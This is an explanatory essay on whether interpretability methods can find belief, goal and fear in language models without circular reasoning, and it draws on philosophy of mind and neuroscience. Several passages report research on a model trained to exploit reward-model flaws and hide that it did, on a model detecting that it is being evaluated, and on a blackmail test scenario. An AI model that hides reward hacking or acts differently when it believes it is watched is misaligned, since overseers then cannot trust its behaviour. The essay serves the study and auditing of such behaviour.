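# Mapping an AI system's internal states onto belief, goal and fear without circularity

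## What activations are and what the three categories mean

A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and other chat assistants run on such models. Between input and output, the model computes a very large quantity of numbers, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability study to find out how it produces its output. They describe some of the patterns they find in psychological terms, as the model's belief about some fact, its goal or its fear. People use these words every day to explain one another, mostly without trouble. It is less clear that the evidence can justify using them for patterns of numbers, because the method used to find a pattern may have assumed its name from the start. Judging a particular case requires knowing what the numbers are, what researchers do with them, and how beliefs, goals and fears differ. Whether any of these systems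 is conscious is a separate question.

### From text to activations

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" to explain to people without technical training how a language model processes text. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One widely studied model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" alone. Each token is then replaced with a long list of numbers, called a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings information to each position, only from earlier positions in the text. This is how the vector at the final "of" comes to reflect that the sentence is about the Colosseum. Another component, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms the vector at each position separately, and much of the retrieval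 of facts seems to happen there. Both components add their results to the existing vector. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

An activation is the vector at a given layer and position. The model uses the last layer's activation at "of" to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Rome" gets the highest probability. To produce a longer reply, the program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the computation again. Each run on an input produces its own activations, but the weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how each layer transforms its vectors, stay the same.

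No part of an activation is labeled as being about Rome. A single number in the list often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for directions, which are patterns across the whole list.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs many texts through the model, records an activation *h* for each, labels each text by whether it has the property, and fits a formula of the form *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*). Fitting sets *W* and *b*, and *g* converts the result into a prediction. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, the activations carry information about the property. Barez and colleagues stress that little else follows. The later layers may never use the information, the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the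 property, and a flexible enough probe can find a pattern in noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original probe's success is poor evidence about the model.

Steering alters the activations during a run. The researcher chooses a vector *v*, often the average activation on texts with some property minus the average on texts without it, and adds a multiple of it, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, did this with emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a specified emotion, for 171 emotion words. For each word, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then had the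 model choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Results like these are good evidence that a direction influences the output, but they don't reveal the mechanism, since the added vector may disturb several things at once.

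An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. *PatchLens* pairs the Colosseum sentence with one about the Eiffel Tower. Copying the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so in that context this one activation was enough to account for the difference between the two answers. A researcher can also copy only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction, to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines interchange interventions and builds on them a general account of when a simple causal explanation is true of a network.

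### Content and attitude

Philosophers use the term "propositional attitude" for states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. Each state combines a content, which is the proposition it is about, with an attitude to that content. Suppose the proposition is that the bridge over the river has collapsed. A driver who believes it takes another road. A saboteur who wants it to be true goes back at night with tools. The engineer responsible for the bridge, who fears it, keeps checking the river gauge. A town planner might only suppose it, to work out how long the detour would be. The content is the same for all four people, so knowing it is not enough to predict what any of them will do.

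The philosopher David Chalmers has built a research programme on this distinction. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that interpreting an AI system means finding its attitudes to propositions. Identifying active concepts is not enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying a whole proposition is not enough either. If a system represents that Australians are unsuccessful, that could be a belief, a goal, an estimate of probability or a supposition made for the sake of argument.

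The difference between a belief and a goal matters in practice. A system that coordinates disaster relief should believe that an earthquake has struck when one has, but a system whose goal is an earthquake would be dangerous. A tool that detected only the content would give the same reading for both. Chalmers makes the same point about lending, where a system may believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or may aim at that result.

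Chalmers widens the terms "belief" and "desire" so that they don't require a mind, which avoids the objection that programs have no minds and so can't believe or desire anything. In this wider sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The hyphenated terms that follow are also meant in this wider sense.

A *belief-like* state follows the evidence and guides action whatever the goal. A driver who believes a bridge is down gives up the belief on seeing it intact, but until then would use it to plan a trip to work or to the hospital. A *goal-like* state selects actions by their expected outcomes and does not lapse merely because the outcome is absent. A saboteur who wants the bridge down does not stop because it is still standing. In a *fear-like* state, a threat changes how the subject processes later information and which actions it favours. An engineer who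 fears the bridge will collapse hears every creak as a crack, and would sooner close the road than wait. The term *drive-like* covers both goal-like and fear-like states, since both push towards or away from an outcome. These are everyday descriptions, which later sections test against experiments. They also depend on one another, since a belief guides action only in combination with some goal, and this is one way a mapping can become circular.

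Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, which philosophers call a dispositional belief. An occurrent attitude is active at the moment, such as the judgement someone makes while comparing two countries' medal counts. Chalmers places a neural network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. Probes, steering and interchange interventions all deal with activations, so they reach a dispositional state only when some input activates it. Researchers have also edited weights directly. In one line of work that Chalmers reviews, they adjusted a middle layer of a language model until it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model would then advise flying to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who had really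 changed their mind would be expected to do both, and Chalmers takes the failure as a sign that the edit had not touched a robust representation of the fact.

### Representing a state and being in it

A calm novelist can write a terrified character. To do this well, the novelist has to keep track of the character's terror, so something in the novelist's head represents fear without being fear. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text about people, so they probably do the same kind of tracking.

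In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined a model partway through working out an answer. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked the model what one of them believes a container holds. In one pair of stories, the first story contained coffee and beer, and the right answer was coffee. The right answer to the second was tea. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the second run into the first. When they did this late in the network, after layer 56, the model's answer changed to "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. They suggest that the activation at those layers does not yet hold the name of a drink but a pointer to a place in the story, roughly "the drink mentioned first", which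 the model then uses to look up the drink in the story it is processing.

This is detailed evidence about how a model represents the beliefs of characters in a story. If the model has a belief-like state of its own here, its content is that the character believes the cup contains coffee. A probe trained to find "the belief that the cup contains coffee" might respond both when the model itself holds that belief and when it only represents a character as holding it.

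The same caution applies to fear. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their emotion vectors from stories about characters, and in conversations these vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text. When the researchers extracted vectors from dialogues, they found nearly the same ones for the current speaker's emotions whether the speaker was the human user, the AI assistant or someone labelled only "Person 1". The other party's emotions had separate directions, which were also not tied to a particular character. The team also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues that included characters who hide what they feel. It identified hidden emotions in held-out examples with 76 per cent accuracy, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content,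 and the researchers declined to conclude that it had detected a lasting state. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore treats the strongest current evidence as evidence of emotion concepts, not of complete artificial emotions.

The distinction between representing fear and being afraid is harder to draw for a language model than for a novelist. A novelist's calm shows in everything they do away from the page. A chat assistant is itself a character whose words the model produces, and the model acts mostly by producing those words. If the model represents the assistant as afraid, and that representation changes what the assistant does next, then the representation plays at least part of fear's functional role (its typical causes and effects). Whether that is enough to count as fear depends on the rest of the role. Beliefs raise a similar difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating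 a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes that the field aim for thought logging, in which a system takes in the computational facts about an AI and lists its propositional attitudes as they come and go. In his example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Each entry gives an attitude as well as a content. The log can't be complete, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. He therefore suggests logging only occurrent (currently active) attitudes or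 the most significant ones.

He reviewed the methods available at the start of 2025 and found that they recovered concepts well, some propositions, and hardly any attitudes. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a few active components out of millions, had yielded components for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and sadness. Probes had done better with propositions, at least in small artificial worlds. One set was used to read from a network's activations which squares of an Othello board held black tiles, and another to read from a model's activations that Greg lives in Italy. Better tools alone would not solve the problem with attitudes, because researchers need labeled examples to train a probe. For a belief-like state, they can label examples by what is true in the artificial world. To label examples for a goal, they would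 already need to know the system's goals by some independent route.

Newer methods describe activations in whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model describes an activation in English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The descriptions contain many attitude words. By this measure, Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26 per cent of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details of the text the model was processing. It also warns that claims about the model's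 reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text.

The attitude words are the least supported part of these descriptions, although the descriptions look like a large step towards a thought log. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, observe that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does. In one experiment they discuss, Anthropic's researchers edited a description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model's outputs changed, and the researchers took this as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally be a representation of the task's instructions or a disposition towards a particular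 output, since either would respond to the same steering in the same direction.

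## Three ways the mapping can assume its own answer

The disagreement over the even-number experiment is largely about whether the word "belief" fits. The researchers supplied the word, as researchers always do, and this is a problem only if they assume that it applies and then report that as a finding. The assumption can enter through the labels on the training examples, the definitions of the states, or the reasoning from behaviour to a state.

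### Circular labels

Suppose a researcher wants to find fear in a language model. She collects ten thousand passages, separates those containing words like "terrified" and "dread" from the rest, and trains a probe on the model's activations to tell the two groups apart. The probe classifies 95 per cent of new passages correctly, and she concludes that the model has an internal state of fear. Her labels are circular because she sorted the passages by a category and then cited the resulting probe as evidence for that category. The experiment does show that the activations carry information about which group a passage belongs to. But a model that predicts text would almost certainly track such words, so the probe would have done just as well whether or not the model had anything like fear.

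Constructing the examples carefully does not remove the problem. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for ambition, envy, investigation and democracy. They used sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write matched pairs, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. The matching makes it hard for a probe to succeed by detecting a superficial pattern. GPT-4o then labelled every example, using instructions that the team refined until its labels agreed with human ones more than 90 per cent of the time. The human annotators used the same definition of ambition as GPT-4o. The probe therefore learns to detect what GPT-4o would label as ambition in a sentence about a person such as Jake.

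The team also ran the random-label check described earlier and a similar one with scrambled inputs. Both are useful, but neither tests what the labels mean, so they can't distinguish a model that detects envy in a text from a model that is envious. The paper mostly claims only that the activations contain the concept, which its evidence supports. The reasoning becomes circular when someone interprets the probe's output as what the model itself feels or wants.

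### How much a firing probe shows

Neuroscientists ran into a related problem with brain scans. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes a study in which mother rats showed more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when suckling their pups than when receiving cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Earlier work had reasoned from reward to activity in the striatum, but they reasoned from the activity to reward, which Poldrack calls reverse inference. This is not a valid deduction, because other processes may activate the same region. Similarly, *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* argues that a pattern that appears when people report anxiety shows that someone is anxious only if it is specific to anxiety.

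A reverse inference can still be evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its strength. Write *S* for "the state is present" and *F* for "the probe fires":

P(*S* | *F*) = P(*F* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*F* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*F* | not *S*) P(not *S*)]

Take 1,000 passages and suppose that the state is present in 5 per cent of them, which is 50. The probe fires on 90 per cent of those, or 45. It also fires on 10 per cent of the other 950, which is 95. Out of 140 firings, 45 are correct, so a firing probe means that the state is present about 32 per cent of the time. The probe has raised the probability from 5 per cent to 32, which is a real gain, but it is still wrong about two times in three. The answer depends heavily on how common the state is and how often the probe fires without it:

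| State present in | Probe fires when present | Probe fires when absent | State present, given a firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of passages | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |

The first row shows what a researcher sees when half the test examples contain the state. Abdelwahab and colleagues used balanced data of this kind, but they propose their probes as monitors for normal operation, where envy or ambition may be rare and accuracy on the balanced set doesn't carry over.

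Poldrack did the calculation using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Broca's area, a region long associated with language, was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not. For someone who starts undecided, activity there raises the probability that language is involved from 0.5 to 0.69, which by a common convention counts as weak evidence.

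These calculations need cases where someone has already established whether the state was present. Poldrack could count language studies only because the database had a category for them, and he warned that its categories were coarse and unlikely to match the organisation of the mind neatly. The problem is worse for the fear probe, because its 90 and 10 per cent would come from passages sorted by emotion words. The 32 per cent would therefore be the probability that a passage contains such words. To get the probability that the model is in a fear-like state, the researcher would need some other way to tell when it is.

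### Selecting and testing on the same data

A network has dozens of layers, many positions and an unlimited number of directions in each activation. A researcher might search these for the combination that best separates frightening passages from calm ones, then report how well it separates those same passages. The result will overstate how well the combination works, because the search also picks up chance differences between the passages. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this double dipping and argued that it distorts results and invalidates statistical tests.

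A simulation on the website of MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, illustrates the effect. Its creators set the true difference between two conditions, A and B, to zero, then picked a brain region by comparing A with another condition, D. In the data used to pick the region, A and B appeared to differ significantly. The distortion disappeared when they picked the region using independent data. Many published studies have used the same data to pick a region and to measure differences there. Begley reported in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte's team had found this mistake in 57 of 134 brain-scan papers published in five leading journals in a single year.

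Double dipping can also create a false division between kinds. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes neurons that show no overall response to a treatment. A researcher splits them by how active they were beforehand and finds that the quiet ones became more active. But neurons that are unusually quiet at one measurement tend to be closer to average at the next, even without treatment, so this result doesn't establish that there are two kinds of neuron. Someone who sorts a model's activations into "strong fear" and "weak fear" and then compares the groups on the same measurements could make the same mistake.

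The rule is to select on one set of passages and test on another. This guards against chance results but not against circular labels, since the new passages will have been sorted by the same words. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* separates circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, in which a result seems new only because the comparison left out something people already knew. We already know that language models represent the words in a text, so a simple count of fear words would be a more demanding comparison for a fear probe than guessing.

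### Circular definition

The philosophical behaviourists of the mid-twentieth century hoped to define mental states as dispositions to behave. To believe that the bridge is down would be, roughly, to be disposed to take another road. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, objected that no belief has its own characteristic behaviour. The driver takes another road only if she wants to get to work. If she wants photographs of the wreckage, she drives to the river with the same belief. The definition of the belief therefore has to mention a desire. If the behaviourist then defines wanting to get to work as being disposed to take whichever road one believes leads there, each definition relies on the other, and someone who understood neither "believe" nor "want" could not use either definition.

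The same gap appears in practice when researchers can observe only a model's behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the main paper on the Anthropic method described earlier, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. They told it to report results accurately and gave it a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. It may have believed the tool was wrong and aimed to give the user the right number, or it may have believed the tool had returned 491 and aimed to report that result. Both combinations of belief and goal fit the behaviour.

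The team made progress by looking for causes they could describe without using either word. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal component contributes to an output. According to the graphs, the model had worked out that the answer ended in 91 before it called the tool. Its reply drew on both this result and the tool's output, but more strongly on its own result. This makes a simple misreading less likely, but it doesn't settle which belief the model had.

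Definitions of belief and desire can depend on each other and still be useful. A Ramsey sentence (explained in the next section) defines all the states of a theory together, by their relations to one another and to inputs and outputs.

### Circular interpretation

Even with good definitions, inferring a state from behaviour can be circular. For example, an AI agent told to book the cheapest flight might book a more expensive one. A researcher might then conclude that the agent must have believed the cheapest flight was full, since the booking would make no sense otherwise. Suppose he explains 200 bookings this way, each time choosing whichever belief makes the booking sensible. He would report that the agent acted rationally on its beliefs in all 200 cases, but an agent that picked flights at random would get the same score.

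People assume rationality in one another all the time, and it usually serves them well. Some such assumption may be unavoidable, since behaviour alone does not separate a system's goals from how well it pursues them, as a theorem in the section on goals shows. The researcher's mistake was to treat the assumption as a result. He could instead have used it to make testable predictions. A rational agent that believes the cheap flight is full should not offer the next customer a seat on it, and should check again when a cancellation notice arrives. If a prediction fails, either the agent did not have the belief or it does not act sensibly on what it believes, and further tests would have to decide between the two.

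### Tools that translate activations into sentences

Researchers have a growing need to read attitudes directly from activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The model's written reasoning may become less useful for this, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

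Natural language autoencoders may pick up circular labels even though their training rewards accurately rebuilt activations and nobody sorts examples into beliefs and fears. A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts. They had asked Opus to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where each text ends. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

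The descriptions kept the summaries' short paragraphs and bold headings throughout later training. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the rebuilt activations improved. The researchers therefore have to supply and maintain readable English, and words like "believes" and "suspects" may, like the bold headings, be carried over from the summaries.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the copy that does the rebuilding seems to rely on the descriptions' ordinary meaning and not on a hidden code. Deleting true claims from the descriptions did more damage on average than deleting false ones, although the pattern was noisy. This deletion test covered only claims about the text that the model was reading. A similar test for attitudes would replace "the model believes this is a test"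 with "the model is imagining a test" and see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If it didn't, the word "believes" would not be helping to rebuild the activation.

A description may also contain the describing model's own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier tools of this type on factual questions, such as what currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the describing model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better tool and the baseline both answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored higher, 68 per cent to 61. When the researchers created cases in which the describing model had knowledge that the model under study lacked, the describing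 model tended to fill in answers from its own knowledge.

This affects one of the newer method's most striking results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score responses during training. Further training had taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it did. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the autoencoder's own training texts never mentioned it. But the describing copy was made from the altered model, so it had the study in its weights too and could have supplied the name itself. The clue is useful to an audit wherever it comes from, but it is weaker evidence that a particular activation contained a belief about reward models.

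### Measuring without a prior standard

A measurement method can assume something about the thing it measures and still work, as the history of the thermometer shows. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, one needs to know the temperature, which already requires a thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists solved this problem. They began with the sensations of hot and cold, which are good enough to establish that boiling water is hotter than ice. They could then use instruments that agreed with sensation in clear cases to correct it in others, such as when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

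Several kinds of thermometer still disagreed with one another between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared them without assuming that any was right. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, since a body can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, where the reading depended on the kind of glass. Air thermometers did much better, even when he varied the density of the air. Regnault assumed that temperature existed, but his experiments could have ruled out any or all of the instruments.

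Psychologists face the same difficulty with traits like anxiety, for which there is no independent standard to check a test against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that the validity of such a test, known as construct validity, depends on a network of predictions. For example, scores on an anxiety test might be expected to rise before surgery and to predict who avoids a stressful task. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment may be at fault, and only more predictions can show which. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) also ask whether a construct such as personality means the same thing for a language model as for a person.

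Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this route when they tested whether their method can detect a model's belief that it is being evaluated. They accept that nobody can observe the belief directly, so they predicted how the method's readings should move. They sampled 50 tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the method's description of any token referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts met this criterion in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Steering towards or away from a vector for being tested moved the readings in the predicted direction in all six evaluations where the team tried both. The team also rewrote test questions as realistic requests, for example turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone puzzled by a lab result.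 The readings then fell or stayed level in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

All of these predictions could have failed, so the work is not circular. But they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Each manipulation that should change that belief also changes how strongly the text or the activations suggest the topic of testing, so a model that represented the idea of a test, without taking itself to be in one, could produce the same pattern. Results from 50 ordinary coding transcripts favour this reading, since the only two the method flagged were conversations about designing evaluations. In another scenario, where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it wrote that it suspected a test more often than the method detected that suspicion. The team attributes this to sampling only 50 tokens from a response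 of several thousand, but the method found no sign of the suspicion even in tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

From here on, a procedure counts as not viciously circular if it could have returned "no such state" or a different division of states. The negative result must be about the state itself. The fear-word probe could have failed, but that would only have shown that the activations did not register certain words in a form the probe could read. A different division is possible only if the procedure sorts states by something other than the three names. A researcher could group a model's internal states by what triggers them and what they change, and only then check whether the groups match belief, goal and fear. Believing and supposing might fall into one group, or threat might be grouped with surprise. A tool that describes activations in English can leave out the word "fear",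 but it cannot easily report a state for which English has no word.

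## Identifying a state with a pattern or with a role

Checking whether a group of internal states matches "belief" or "fear" requires knowing what would count as a match. Philosophers faced the same problem with brains in the 1950s and 1960s, when they debated whether a mental state such as pain could be a state of the nervous system. Identity theorists held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, while functionalists held that a state counts as pain because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The American philosopher David Lewis combined the two answers and showed how to define belief and desire together without the circularity that had troubled the behaviourists.

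### From a correlation to an identity

U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed the identity theory in the 1950s. In the usual example, pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Place and Smart thought that "pain" and "C-fibre firing" name one state, as "water" and "H2O" name one substance. They did not think that the word "pain" means anything about nerves, since people complained of pain long before anyone had heard of C-fibres.

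Observation alone could show at most that pain and C-fibre firing always occur together, which would also be true if the firing caused the pain or if some third thing caused both. Defenders of the identity theory usually appealed to simplicity to argue that the two are identical. As *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?* recounts, Smart saw science increasingly treating organisms as physical and chemical mechanisms, and he found it odd to suppose that sensations stood outside the rest of nature, with laws of their own.

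Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, argued that the right evidence would force us to identify a mental state with a physical state. He compared mental states with the unlocked state of a combination bicycle lock. Someone who has never looked inside the lock still knows that being unlocked is the state that setting the combination typically causes, and in which the lock typically opens at a gentle pull. Suppose she takes the lock apart and finds that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs, and that a gentle pull opens the lock when the slots are aligned. She can then deduce, without appealing to simplicity, that the alignment of the slots is the state of being unlocked for locks of this type.

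The argument about the mind has the same form:

1. Mental state *M* is whichever state fills causal role *R*. (This is what "*M*" means.)
2. Physical state *P* fills role *R*. (Science discovers this.)
3. So *M* is *P*.

D. M. Armstrong defended much the same view in 1968, describing a mental state as a state of a person that is apt to bring about a certain sort of behaviour.

Suppose someone fits the lock with a lamp wired to light up whenever the slots are in line. The lamp is lit exactly when the lock is unlocked, but it does nothing to open the lock, which works just as well without it. Lewis made this point against philosophers who think experiences are non-physical things that accompany brain states according to strict laws but have no physical effects. He argued that such things could not be experiences, because part of an experience's role is to produce behaviour. Even a perfect correlation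 cannot establish the second premise, because that premise is about what causes the state and what the state causes.

A probe may detect threatening text perfectly by reading a state that the model makes no use of. Steering and interchange interventions bear on the second premise more directly because they change the state and measure the effects. Each intervention still tests only a few effects, and a role also includes typical causes.

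Roles also explain how two such different descriptions could pick out one thing. Max Black objected to Smart that if "pain" and "C-fibre firing" differ in meaning but name the same state, each must pick it out by a different property, and the property behind "pain" seems irreducibly mental. Lewis answered that "pain" picks out its state by what the state does. Similarly, "fear" might pick out a pattern in a model by the pattern's causes and effects, while a list of coordinates picks out the same pattern by its position.

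Lewis also had to assume that physics can explain every physical event, which some dualists reject. The corresponding assumption about a language model is safe, because the model's outputs follow from its inputs, weights and any random draws by arithmetic that a researcher can rerun. If anything in the model fills the role of a belief, it is therefore part of that computation.

### The same role in different systems

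Hilary Putnam argued that the identity theory ties minds too closely to human biology. If pain is C-fibre firing, nothing without C-fibres can be in pain, however much its behaviour and internal organisation resemble ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the standard counterexamples, Martians with silicon-based states and inorganic androids. These examples illustrate multiple realisation, the idea that states of many physical types could fill, or realise, the same role.

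Putnam modelled the mind on an abstract computing machine. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates the idea with a two-state machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In S1, a ten-cent coin produces a Coke, while a five-cent coin produces nothing and moves the machine to S2. In S2, a five-cent coin produces a Coke, a ten-cent coin produces a Coke and five cents change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. This is a complete description of both states. Levers, transistors, or a clerk who remembers whether the customer has already paid five cents could realise them, and it is hard to think of a physical property that all these arrangements share and nothing else has.

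Lewis accepted that different states might fill the same role in different creatures, so he identified a mental state with a physical state only within a given kind of creature. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) writes this restricted identity as *M*-in-*K* = *P*, where *M* is the mental state, *K* the kind of creature and *P* the physical state. Pain in humans may be one physical state and pain in Martians another, much as the winning lottery number changes from week to week.

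For language models, the natural choice for *K* is a single trained model. Two models need not use the same direction for anything, even if they share a design and differ only in the random weights they started with. The result to aim for is therefore "fear in this model is this pattern", and a researcher who establishes it for one model can't assume it holds for another.

Lewis also warned against finding differences too easily. He imagined two calculators that store the digit to be carried in a register selected by a switch, which is set to register A in one machine and B in the other. It would be a mistake to conclude that carrying is a different state in each, because both machines store the carried digit in whichever register the switch selects. Two models might likewise store the same information in different directions, with later layers in each adapted to read the right one. A description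 that includes those later layers may fit both models even though the directions differ.

This leaves open whether the word "fear" should name the pattern or something more general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes realiser functionalists, who identify a mental state with whatever fills the role, from role functionalists, who identify it with the property of having something that fills the role. Lewis sided with the realiser functionalists because he thought the general property was too miscellaneous to cause anything. He thought crediting it with effects would be even worse than saying that a piece of meat was cooked because it was either fried in one place or boiled in another. Role functionalists object that on his view a human and a Martian who are both in pain don't literally share a mental state.

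Researchers can use both the pattern and the role. They need the pattern to steer a model, because only a pattern can be added to its activations. Comparing two models whose patterns have nothing in common requires the role. Researchers should not treat a pattern from one model as the definition of fear in every system.

### Defining several states at once

None of this helps until someone specifies the role, and anyone who tries faces the same difficulty the behaviourists did, because the role of a belief involves desires and vice versa. Lewis found a general solution in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), building on an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He introduces it with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

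A detective assembles everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Last week Y and Z conferred in a bar in Reading. On Tuesday night Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and X fired three shots into the study. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they can follow the story because the names stand for whoever did these things. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, fit the story and that no other trio does, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

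To apply the method to any theory, begin by writing the theory as one long sentence, *T*(*t*₁, …, *tₙ*). The *t*'s are the new names, and every other word is one that people already understand. These other words needn't describe observations. They can include mathematics and words such as "because". Next, replace the new names with variables to get *T*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*). Putting "there are" in front gives the Ramsey sentence:

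∃*x*₁ … ∃*xₙ* *T*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*)

In the detective's case, it is the whole story beginning "There are three people such that …". The last step defines each name by its place. If exactly one series of things satisfies *T*, then *t*₁ names the first thing in it, *t*₂ the second, and so on.

To define "belief", "desire" and "pain", Lewis uses common-sense psychology as his theory *T*. He proposed collecting the platitudes that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, about how stimuli, mental states and bodily responses cause one another. The theory doesn't need a separate name for each thing a person might believe, because Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates a person to a proposition, just as temperature relates an object to a number. The platitudes use variables for the contents of attitudes, so only the names of the attitudes themselves need defining.

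In Block's example, the whole theory is that skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. On this theory, someone is in pain if there are two states such that skin damage causes the first, the first causes both "Ouch" and the second, the second causes a wrinkled brow, and the person is in the first. This condition doesn't contain the words "pain" or "worry", so a reader who knew neither could still use the definition.

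The method works for the same reason that simultaneous equations do. The behaviourist's two definitions resemble *x* = 10 − *y* and *y* = 10 − *x*, where the second equation adds no information to the first. If the second is replaced with *x* − *y* = 4, the only solution is *x* = 7 and *y* = 3. Both equations still contain both unknowns, but together they now provide enough independent information to solve for them. In a psychological theory, that information comes from the links between mental states and things that are not mental states, such as skin damage and cries of "Ouch".

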